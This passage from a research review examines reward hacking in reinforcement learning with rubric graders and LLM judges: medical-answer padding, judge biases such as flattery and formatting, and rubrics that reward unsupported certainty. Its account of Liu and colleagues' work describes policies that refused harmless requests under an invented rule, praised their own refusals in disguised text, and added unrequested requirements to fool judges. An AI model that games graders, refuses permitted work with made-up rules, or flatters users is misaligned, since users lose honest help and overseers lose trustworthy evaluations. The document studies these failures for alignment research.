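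So the trained policy may include the urgent advice but bury it in surplus material, rather than leave it out as the reply in the 6/9 example does. This failure involves both omission, because no criterion penalised the surplus material, and compensation, because much of that material earned points.

Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise the missing penalties, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mainly blames scoring criteria separately and adding up the points. Its results are consistent with both explanations. Grouping the same criteria so that they had to be met together recovered about nine of the 28 lost points, and adding one criterion to the ordinary checklist, for giving a direct and relevant answer, recovered about eight.

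Tests of simpler explanations gave worse results. Halving the length limit made answers 42 per cent shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. Tripling the weight of critical criteria, while removing credit for formatting and duplicates, left it at 25.3. A shorter answer can evidently still contain the wrong things, and weighting one criterion more heavily does not stop the policy from collecting credit for the others.

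The size of the fall depends heavily on the judge. Doubao-lite, from the same ByteDance family as the training grader, scored appropriateness at 78.0 before training and 69.8 afterwards, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna scored it at 33.7 and 14.4. When shown pairs of answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66 per cent of the pairs it decided, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94 per cent. All these measures favour the untrained model. On physician-labelled data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

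The comparison also makes the untrained model look better than it was. According to the study, its high appropriateness came partly from cautious answers that left most of the detailed criteria unmet. Training added useful content, but the parent now has to find the important part.

### Incentives visible before training

The researchers could see much of this incentive without training anything. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, one kind of edit at a time, and recorded the change in rubric score on a 100-point scale.

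| Edit to the answer | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Name a specific item from the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 |

Rewording alone moves the score by about a point, so the drop from deleting the most important advice is about the size of the noise. If the two effects simply add, an answer that lost its key recommendation and gained one medical term would score more than 6 points higher. The needless test loses no points because the rubric omits any criterion against it.

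The gain from naming an item probably combines two failures, one in the rubric and one in the grading. Some criteria require only a mention, so a bare name correctly earns credit. Others also require an explanation, so giving credit for a bare name is a grading error. The edits do not show how much of the 7.3-point gain comes from each.

### Why medicine loses most and writing gains

The same study trained policies in four domains and compared them on 200 prompts each. The judge applied four general criteria: whether the answer dealt with the main request first, suited the user's situation, avoided unnecessary material and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The appropriateness figures below therefore use a different measure from the HealthBench figures. The last two columns show how much the rubric score changed when the untrained model's answers were edited.

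| Domain | Appropriateness after training | Naming an item | Adding unrequested substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medicine probably falls furthest because its rubrics reward padding with bare terms as well as with real but unwanted explanation. Many of its criteria need little more than a mention. A typical science criterion might require the answer to derive the threshold energy of a reaction, which takes more than naming the concept. Adding a name left the score unchanged in 195 of the 300 science answers. The science policy had to add real material, which still made its answers less focused.

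This account does not explain the results for writing, which should have got worse. Writing rubrics also rewarded unrequested substance, and adding it made answers fail the criterion on surplus material more often than in any other domain. The researchers suggested that a writing policy might work new material into a piece, while a medical policy adds it at the end. But when they compared the two placements using similar amounts of material, placement made little difference to the score, and they leave the question open. The untrained model also scored lowest in writing, at 38.9 against 45.6 to 52.2 in other domains, so it had more room to improve. Added detail may also improve a story more than it improves emergency advice, though the researchers did not test that.

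The domains differ in their rubrics as well as their subjects. Science questions had 7.5 criteria on average, some with negative weights, while the other domains had 27 to 32 criteria with positive weights. Four domains are too few to tell whether the subject or the rubric's structure matters more.

The science results also show that a longer answer is not always worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy's answers in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 90 per cent of the pairs it decided. The trained answers covered more of each research question but also included more surplus material. Someone surveying a field may welcome the broader coverage despite the surplus, but such an answer would serve a parent deciding whether to go to hospital poorly.

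### Rubrics for questions that have no answer

In the cases so far, the criteria have been sound, though sometimes incomplete or badly combined. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether language models write sound criteria when an honest answer has to disappoint the person asking. Each task combines a small packet of documents with pressure to draw a conclusion that the documents cannot support. A separate certificate, hidden from the rubric writer, lists what an honest answer may and may not claim.

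One task requires a single percentage, without hedging, for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and give no such figure. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model still gave 20 of its 100 points for answering "0.0%" on prevention, reasoning that no trial exists. It gave another 15 for stating one number and 15 for showing no uncertainty. An answer written to fit the rubric scored 100, while an honest one explaining why the figure cannot be known scored 36. The grader followed its instructions, but the rubric treated missing evidence as evidence of no effect, so an answer had to make an unsupported claim to meet that criterion.

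To measure how often this happens, Qin and colleagues had eleven models write rubrics for 150 such tasks. Claude Opus 5 then read each rubric and wrote an answer designed to score as highly as possible. A grader scored both this answer and a prepared honest one, and Opus 5 checked the designed answer against the certificate. An attack succeeded if the designed answer violated the certificate and scored at least as high as the honest one. Success rates ranged from 8 per cent against rubrics written by Opus 5 to 26 per cent against those written by GPT-5.4-mini.

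Attacks on rubrics written by three Claude models succeeded on 52 to 60 per cent of the tasks with too little evidence, but on none of those built on a false premise. A document that contradicts the question gives the rubric writer something specific to require. When the evidence is thin, the writer has to recognise that the answer should admit this, even though the question asks for a definite answer.

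Detailed criteria can make a rubric easier to game. On 45 especially hard tasks, a generic rubric that asked for a decisive, well-cited answer and penalised hedging let through 64 per cent of attacks. Seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that did no better. Qin and colleagues suggest that a criterion such as "state the threshold" shows the attacker which unsupported claim to make. The other four models wrote rubrics that did better than the generic one, so specific criteria need not have this effect.

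No attack succeeded on the same 45 tasks when the rubrics were written directly from the certificates. This shows that a rubric can reward honesty on these questions, but the result is partly circular, because the same certificates were used to determine which answers counted as dishonest. The absolute success rates are also uncertain, because they depend on which model checks the answers against the certificates. For one set of attacks, with the same rubrics, answers and scores, the rate was 33 per cent when Opus 5 did the checking, 67 per cent with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76 per cent with GPT-5.6-sol.

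An attacker who reads the rubric is a harsher test than ordinary use. In a small trial without such an attacker, a model that had never seen the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 hard tasks. On 13 tasks, the answer with the highest rubric score was honest. On the other five, none of the answers was honest, so no scoring method could have picked an honest one. However, training puts far more pressure on a rubric than choosing among five ordinary answers does. Qin and colleagues did not train a model on these rubrics, so they did not measure how far training would move its answers towards the attacker's.

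## How answers exploit a holistic judge's stylistic biases and leniency

A holistic judge scores an answer without a list of criteria, but a policy can still earn easy points from it. Judging models tend to reward features such as length, formatting or a confident tone regardless of the answer's substance, a tendency called *stylistic bias*. A related weakness is *leniency*, which means giving an answer the benefit of the doubt, for example by accepting self-praise in the answer as true.

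Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of answer *y* to prompt *x*, *B* is the combined effect of the judge's biases, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when the average of *B* rises during training while the average of $r_{\text{true}}$ stays level or falls.

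The noise tends to cancel out, like a rubric grader's random mistakes, but the bias does not, and GRPO can magnify it. Suppose four replies to the parent of the feverish baby all deserve a 7, and the judge gives one of them 7.2 because it uses bullet points. GRPO divides each score's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so the bulleted reply gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the other three get about −0.6. A two-point bias would produce the same advantages. Early in training, replies differ enough in quality that a small bias has little effect. Later, the policy may have learned the easy improvements or reached the limit of its ability, and its replies become about equally good. Bias then accounts for more of the difference between their scores, and so for more of what training reinforces.

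The sum is a simplification because it makes bias depend only on the answer. Flattery, for instance, depends on the user's opinion as well. Bias and quality are also hard to separate in practice. If a judge scores long answers higher, it may be biased toward length, or the long answers may be better. Researchers therefore try to measure bias with pairs of answers that differ in only one feature.

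### Length and formatting

Length was one of the first biases researchers found in model judges, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* described it in 2023. Recent measurements differ on how much of it remains. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models from early 2026 such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary chat answers with human preferences, the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They contrast this with effects of 20 to 40 per cent reported in the 2023 literature.

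*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used controlled pairs instead. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and a fair judge should have called a tie. Other pairs gave the same content once as plain prose and once in markdown, the code for headings, bold type and bullet points. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted answer minus the share for the other, so zero means no preference. All five of Soumik's judges also appear in the larger study.

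| Judge | Preference for markdown (Soumik) | Preference for the longer answer (Soumik) | Correlation with length (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 0.003 |

The same model can therefore appear to have no length bias on one test and a strong bias on another. The MT-Bench answers differ in many ways, so other differences could mask a bias toward padding. A correlation this close to zero is a little surprising, since even a fair judge should favour some longer answers for being more complete. Soumik's pairs isolate length better, but there are only 50 of them, and some of the added text may have been useful. The controlled pairs are more relevant to training, because a policy that pads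 its answers produces much the same contrast between padded and unpadded text.

Formatting had a larger effect than length in four of the five judges, and people only partly share this preference. On 30 of Soumik's pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57 per cent of the time on average, while four of the judges chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time. An earlier study, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), found that people liked structure nearly as much as models did. Judging models preferred an answer rewritten as a list in 89.5 per cent of cases, and trained preference models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 per cent of these pairs. Where readers like lists, the judge's preference is sound on average, but the policy still has an incentive to use a list when a parent needs one clear sentence.

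A judge can also have a bias that the policy cannot exploit. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one particular position about 69 per cent of the time, whatever the answers contained. The policy does not control where its answer appears, so if the developers randomise the order, position bias adds noise to training without favouring any way of writing.

### Flattery

To measure flattery, Bharadwaj and colleagues generated 100 questions in which the user expresses an opinion. A language model rewrote an answer to agree with the user more warmly, then rewrote that version to remove the flattery, so both answers in each pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

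Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet preferred the flattering version of an answer roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Preference models trained on human choices matched people more closely on flattery, but on jargon and vagueness they contradicted the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

Across the five features studied (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), a preference model's choices had an average correlation of +0.36 with the presence of the feature, compared with −0.12 for human choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues trace part of this difference to the training data. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one contained jargon, 54.4 per cent. A model trained on such data can learn to rely on the feature itself, even when a person would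 disregard it.

Flattery does the most harm when the user is wrong, as when a parent asks for confirmation that a fever is only teething. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several preference models on questions with known answers, adding a line in which the user suggests a wrong one. Where a model had originally favoured the correct answer, it switched to favouring the user's wrong answer in 12 to 87 per cent of cases, depending on the model and question set. The highest rate came from an older model on school mathematics.

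*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preferences and found that the chosen answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, and the largest margins often appeared where agreement was appropriate, so it would be too simple to conclude that people reward flattery and models copy them. A preference model trained on those choices would have to learn when agreement is deserved, which is harder than learning that people tend to prefer it.

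### A model's preference for its own style

Judges also seem to favour answers from their own model or its relatives, but this bias is hard to separate from quality, since a strong model may rate its own answers highly because they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted judgment of each answer's quality from the score the model gives itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge may also choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. The paper compares how often a judge favours its own poor answer with how often it favours an equally poor one from another model of similar ability, and counts only the excess as self-preference.

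Self-preference can vanish under stricter controls. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found no self-preference, and even a small bias in favour of others' work, when the judge did not know who had produced the work. Labelling work as the judge's own raised its score and labelling it as another's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

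In training, answers normally carry no such label, so self-preference could operate only through style. *Beyond the Surface* lists writing style as one of the factors behind self-preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favour models from their own family, including when they grade with rubrics. A policy might therefore gain points by drifting towards its judge's writing style. But these studies scored finished answers and trained no policy, so they don't show whether this drift happens or how much it would distort the reward. The more immediate risk is that a reference judge from the same family as the training judge has the same preferences and fails to detect the gaming.

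### Which biases training amplifies

A judge's bias has no effect on the policy unless some of the policy's answers already show the feature. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a formula for how far a feature spreads. They developed it for flattery, but it applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. If a share *p* of the untrained policy's answers to a prompt have the feature, training changes that share by

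$$\Delta p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

$m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over answers with the feature, where $r$ is an answer's reward and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes for reward. $m_0$ is the same average over answers without the feature, and $Z$ is the average over all answers. The feature spreads if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. When $\beta$ is small, this means the feature spreads if answers that have it score higher on average than answers that don't, for whatever reason.

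The factor $p(1-p)$ makes rare features spread slowly. Suppose a line of self-praise raises an answer's reward by 0.5 and changes nothing else, and $\beta$ is 2. If 20 per cent of answers contain such a line before training, about 40 per cent will afterwards. If only 1 per cent contain one, the share rises to just 2.7 per cent. Under stronger optimization the share would keep growing, and faster as the feature became more common.

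Strong optimisation can also change which features spread. The exponential heavily weights the highest rewards, so a feature can spread even if answers with it score poorly on average, as long as a few score extremely well. The formula describes idealised training, which practical algorithms only approximate. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and caused flattery to drift in every configuration they tried.

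### Training against a known bias

A judge's natural biases occur together, so a researcher who sees a policy go wrong can rarely say which bias caused it. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem in their test environment, CHERRL, by adding a bias they chose themselves. One judge scores each answer normally, and a second judge adds a bonus of 0.5 if the answer has a chosen feature. The bonus is large for a feature irrelevant to the task, since an answer needs a normal score of only just above 0.5 to count as successful. The policy trains on the total, while the researchers record the two parts separately.

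The experiments tested four features: certain words, a tone marked by blessings, self-praise, and a fixed three-part format. The policy was Qwen3-4B, and both judges were Qwen3.5-27B. Each feature had one run on health questions from HealthBench and one on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking.

The researchers defined onset as the step at which the bonus had visibly raised the average score and the feature was common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried twelve combinations of thresholds and used the most frequent result. At onset, very roughly one answer in five was earning the bonus.

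| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio before onset | Onset (training step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Tone | – | None |
| Health | Three-part format | – | None |

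The odds ratio divides the odds that a successful answer has the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. It uses answers from the first 60 steps, before any hacking began. A value above 1 means the feature is more common among successful answers, and a value below 1 means it is less common.

Features that accompany good answers spread sooner. When such an answer wins, training reinforces everything in it, so a favoured word gains from both the answer's real merits and the bonus. Self-praise appeared more often in poor answers, whose lower ordinary scores offset part of the bonus. The formula from Shapira and colleagues would predict this. The bonus was the same in every run, so the difference in reward between answers with and without the feature depended on how good those answers otherwise were.

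The pattern is clear within each task but less regular across the two. The feature with the highest odds ratio had only the third-earliest onset, and two features with similar ratios (0.86 and 0.91) had onsets 210 steps apart. The odds ratio also leaves out how common a feature was initially, which matters a great deal in the formula. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity is why tone never took hold in the instruction tasks, nor the format in the health questions, and that much longer runs might have been needed.

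Once a feature had taken hold, its use usually grew by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part format, which, in the one run where it spread, took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 per cent of high-scoring answers. Changing the size of the bonus made little difference. To find out why, the researchers asked the untrained policy to produce each feature 300 times. It produced the words every time, the tone in 99 per cent of attempts and the self-praise in 95 per cent, but the format in only 66 per cent. If the policy often fails to produce a feature even when asked, many of its attempts during training will earn nothing, which plausibly explains the slow spread. This explanation rests on one slow run with one small model.

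### What each bias cost

Wang and colleagues then tested the trained policies on outside benchmarks. They used HealthBench for policies from the health runs and IFBench, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, for those from the instruction runs. The last column gives the instruction policies' scores on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

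| Training | HealthBench | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 | 10.3 |
| Without a bonus | 47.4 | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Bonus for words | 44.4 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Bonus for tone | 43.2 | – | – |
| Bonus for format | – | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 | 10.5 |

Every bonus reduced the benefit of training on the task itself, but by widely varying amounts. On HealthBench, the policies that learned favoured words or a warm tone still scored slightly higher than the untrained model. The self-praising policy scored 36.1, well below both the untrained model and the policy trained without a bonus, which scored 47.4. Adding a favoured word takes little away from an answer, but self-praise may displace useful content or lead the policy to claim success instead of achieving it. The experiment did not test these explanations.

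The Arena-Hard column suggests that relying on another model's overall preference can miss gaming. The self-praising policy had the worst IFBench score but scored higher on Arena-Hard than the policy trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also favored the habits the policy had learned. This remains unconfirmed, since the gap is only two points and the self-praising health policy showed no such gain.

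CHERRL is also evidence about rubric graders. Its judge uses a rubric to give the ordinary score, and the researchers then add the bonus. The policy still learned to exploit the bonus, so written criteria offer no protection against a stylistic bias that affects the final score. A rubric grader could introduce such a bias while marking the criteria, for instance by accepting a vague claim more readily when the answer states it confidently.

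The experiment shows how a policy responds to a bias whose size the researchers chose. A natural bias may be much weaker, apply only to some questions, or overlap with real quality. The ordinary judge presumably had biases too, since Wang and colleagues call it unbiased only in the sense that nobody had added a bonus to its score. The onsets are therefore a guide to the order in which features spread, but they do not predict when gaming would begin with an ordinary judge.

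### Larger judges and judges that reason

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tested whether more capable judges are stricter. Its holistic judges gave each answer a single score from 0 to 9. The reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which was also the strong grader in the Scale AI experiment. It scored about 164,000 answers, and the researchers used those scores to train smaller Qwen3 models to imitate it.

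Some of the small judges gave a score immediately. Others were *reasoning judges*, which write out an analysis before scoring. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the reference judge's analyses and scores, then improved through reinforcement learning. Each judge supplied the reward for training three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters, in runs of up to 1,200 steps. During training, the reference judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 separate prompts.

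Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while the reference judge's scores rose at first and then fell. The non-reasoning judges ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Larger ones generally delayed the decline and let the policy reach a higher peak, but none prevented it. A penalty for moving too far from the original policy did not prevent it either, nor did giving the largest of these judges a rubric.

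Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters learned to deceive the reference judge as well. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then steeply, and the researchers discovered the deception when they read the answers. One of these policies, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, refused ordinary, harmless requests and justified the refusal with a rule it had made up. It then praised the refusal in remarks formatted so that a judge might not recognize them as the policy's own words. The researchers inspected more than 100 answers and found the same approach throughout.

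This worked because the reference judge leniently accepted the invented rule as real, although nothing in the user's request supported it. If the rule had been real, refusing would have been correct. Liu and colleagues had seen similar tricks in preliminary runs, so their judging instructions already contained rules against them. They rewrote the instructions several more times to target this pattern, but the reference judge still failed to detect it.

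The approach also worked on a judge that was not used in the experiment. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, the Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent, just behind OpenAI's o3, at 92.4, and ahead of much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. The approach was less effective on the section with difficult technical and practical prompts, where the policy scored 39.1 per cent. The other two policies scored lower on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the underlying models.

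A similar trick worked on a judge that compares two answers. Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy with a reasoning judge of this kind, and the policy scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on the difficult prompts. Its answers added requirements that the user had not mentioned and then satisfied them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own, which put the competing answer at a disadvantage. Arena-Hard's statistical correction for style did not remove this disadvantage.

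### Why reasoning made the gaming more persuasive

Reasoning alone does not explain these results. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges only by reinforcement learning, without showing them the reference judge's written analysis, the policies behaved like those from the non-reasoning runs, scoring well with their own judge but losing points with the reference judge. Training judges on shorter analyses also lowered the policies' reference scores, and the shortest analyses led to the worst hacking. A reasoning judge with only 1.7 billion parameters reduced the decline but did not stop it.

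The researchers conclude that access to the reference judge's reasoning is essential for a policy to score well with that judge. Another possible reading is more worrying: a small judge that learns to reason like the reference judge may also acquire its blind spots, so whatever fools the small judge is likely to fool the reference judge too. If the small judge has different weaknesses, the policy learns tricks that don't fool the reference judge, and the drop in the reference score at least shows developers that something is wrong.

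The late, steep rise in the reference scores fits the formula from Shapira and colleagues. An answer that combines an invented rule with praise for following it must be very rare in an untrained model, and either part alone may earn nothing, so training has little to reinforce for hundreds of steps. Once some versions earn close to the maximum score, they outscore the honest answers in their groups, and their share grows quickly. Liu and colleagues likewise suggest that the policies had to explore for a long time before finding an effective strategy, but the researchers did not trace how it developed.

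### Why agreement on a fixed test did not predict resistance

Before using the judges in training, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each one agreed with the reference judge on 738 examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. The scores did little to predict what happened in training.

| Training judge | Agreement before training | Reference judge's scores for the policies |
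|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | Rose steeply, through gaming |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | Rose steeply, through gaming |
| 8B, reasoning from reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Did not stay high |
| 8B, medium-length reasoning learned from the reference judge | 86.0 | Mixed, and lower on average than with full reasoning |

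Three judges had almost the same agreement with the reference judge, close to 86, but led to three different outcomes. The 14B judge had higher agreement than the 4B reasoning judge, but the reference judge stopped rating the 14B judge's policies highly and continued to rate the others' policies highly.

The test examples came from the same collection as the judges' training data, with answers written by ordinary models. Agreement on such a set shows how a judge handles common kinds of answer. Training keeps shifting a policy's answers towards whatever the judge overrates. Suppose a judge is right about every answer except those with one odd feature, which appears in 1 answer in 100 and always gets the top score. The judge would be 99 per cent accurate on a fixed test. But if the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, the feature would appear in about 8 per cent of these groups and win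 nearly every time. Training would make the feature more common, and the judge's accuracy on the policy's new answers would fall even though the judge had not changed.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers about images and tend to prefer the more informative answer, even when it is wrong. In the original test set, the more informative answer was misleading in 32 per cent of cases, and the judges were right more than 65 per cent of the time. When the researchers raised the share of misleading cases to half, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. Reinforcement learning can push that share far above half.

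*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on 1,147 pairs of answers, including many in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident than the better one. Judges without a rubric mostly chose correctly in 40 to 50 per cent of cases, no better than chance. The scores are low partly because the researchers selected pairs likely to mislead a judge. Training a policy against a judge similarly selects for misleading answers, without anyone intending it.

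A consistent judge can still be biased or easily persuaded. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave almost the same verdicts when they repeated a test, although both strongly favoured answers in one position. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) found that two OpenAI judges were stable when asked again in neutral terms but reversed 49 per cent of their verdicts when someone argued for the other answer. A policy cannot reply to its judge during training, but it can put its arguments into the answer, as the policies that praised their own refusals did.

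## The two grading styles compared under training

Policies have learned to game both rubric graders and holistic judges, but mostly in experiments that differ in their models, tasks and length of training. To tell which failures come from the grading style, researchers have to change the style and hold everything else fixed. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports an experiment in which researchers trained the same small model on the same medical prompts, with the same grader and identically worded criteria, and varied only how the grader turned the checklist into a score.

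### One checklist scored in three ways

In every version, the grader (Doubao-mini, from ByteDance) read the answer and the whole checklist. In separate scoring, it judged each criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the verdicts. In grouped scoring, another model sorted the criteria into two to five groups before training, roughly following the stages of a medical consultation. The grader passed a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. In overall scoring, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, the grader gave a single score from 1 to 10.

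The table gives averages over three training runs of the 4B model. As before, appropriateness is the score on the physicians' held-out criteria, and coverage is the score on the detailed checklists.

| Scoring during training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Separate | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
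| Overall | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

Grouped and overall scoring both beat separate scoring on both measures. The difference is unlikely to come from one unusual run, since the worst run with grouped scoring reached 31.9 for appropriateness and the best with separate scoring reached 28.4. The order was the same for the 8B model, which scored 29.5 with separate scoring, about 41 with grouped and 47.6 with overall, down from 62.5 before training.

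Separate scoring therefore causes some of the harm, but most of it remained under every kind of scoring. With overall scoring, the 4B model recovered 10.7 of the 28.1 points it had lost, and its answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

### What grouping changes

The grouped score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in I_k} c_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group *k*, $W_k$ is the sum of their weights, and $c_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 if it does not. (For a criterion with a negative weight, $c_i$ is 1 if the answer avoids the fault, and the weight counts as positive.) The product is 1 only when every criterion in the group holds, so one miss costs the answer the whole group.

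Suppose the fever rubric puts the danger signs and the baby's age in one group, worth 5 points, and the four minor tips in another, worth 4.

| Reply to the parent | Separate scoring | Grouped scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the danger signs and asks the age, with no tips | 5/9 | 5/9 |
| Asks the age and gives all four tips, with no danger signs | 6/9 | 4/9 |
| Gives the danger signs and all four tips, but does not ask the age | 7/9 | 4/9 |

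Grouping reverses the order of the first two replies, so training would now favour the safer one. But a sensible reward depends on choosing sensible groups, as the last row shows. A reply that mentions the danger signs gets the same score as one that doesn't, because failing to ask the baby's age cancels the credit for mentioning them.

Grouping also changes how much the policy gains by improving on one criterion. If $p_i$ is the probability that an answer meets criterion *i*, and the criteria are independent of one another, the expected score rises with $p_i$ at the rate

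$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W_k}{\sum_l W_l} \prod_{j \in I_k,\, j \neq i} p_j$$

Under separate scoring, a policy that becomes 30 percentage points more likely to suggest light clothing gains about 0.03, whatever else it writes. Under grouped scoring, the gain depends on the other three tips. If each appears in 30 per cent of replies, the gain is below 0.004. If each appears in 90 per cent, it is nearly 0.1, about three times the gain under separate scoring. A stray tip therefore adds almost nothing to the score, but a policy that can easily produce the full set is still rewarded for doing so. This may partly explain why the answers stayed so long. The researchers point out that group scores are still added together, so a policy can make up for failing one group by passing another.

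Merging each checklist into one pass-or-fail description would prevent that, but when the researchers did this, about two thirds of the groups of answers that GRPO compared received identical rewards, which give the policy no training signal. Appropriateness was 36.9, but coverage was 33.5, slightly below the 35.0 for a version with several such descriptions.

Strict pass-or-fail verdicts do not seem essential either. A version with four levels of credit for each group scored 36.3 for appropriateness, almost the same as its all-or-nothing counterpart. The researchers conclude that the advantage these schemes share is that no criterion earns points on its own.

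### Why one overall score did as well

Overall scoring uses no groups or formula, yet it did at least as well as grouping. The edited answers that showed what separate scoring rewards suggest a reason. The researchers also scored those answers under the other two schemes, and the table shows how their scores changed, in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Separate | Grouped | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
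| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Meet a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouped and overall scoring both remove most of the reward for inserting a bare medical term. Only overall scoring clearly penalises the needless test, which no criterion mentions. A grader can count an unlisted fault against an answer when it gives one score for the whole answer, but not when it can only return verdicts on the listed criteria.

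Losing the key recommendation doesn't lower any of the three kinds of score by much more than the noise. The formula may explain this for grouped scoring. The untrained model fails most of the detailed criteria, so many of its answers had probably already failed the relevant group and couldn't lose any more points there. That explanation doesn't apply to overall scoring, where a single number from 1 to 10 may be too coarse to reflect one missing sentence, or the grader may have missed the omission.

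### Omission or aggregation

In the medical runs, the researchers also tested the extra criterion for a direct and relevant answer under both separate and overall scoring. This helps to weigh omission, which Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise, against aggregation, the main cause according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The figures are for appropriateness.

| Scoring | Original checklist | With the extra criterion |
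|---|---|---|
| Separate | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Overall | 36.7 | 44.1 |

The extra criterion added 8.2 points under separate scoring and 7.4 under overall scoring. Switching from separate to overall scoring added 10.7 points without the criterion and 9.9 with it. Each change added nearly as much with the other in place as without it, which suggests that omitting the criterion and aggregating separate scores each independently caused part of the loss. Together the two changes recovered 64 per cent of the loss.

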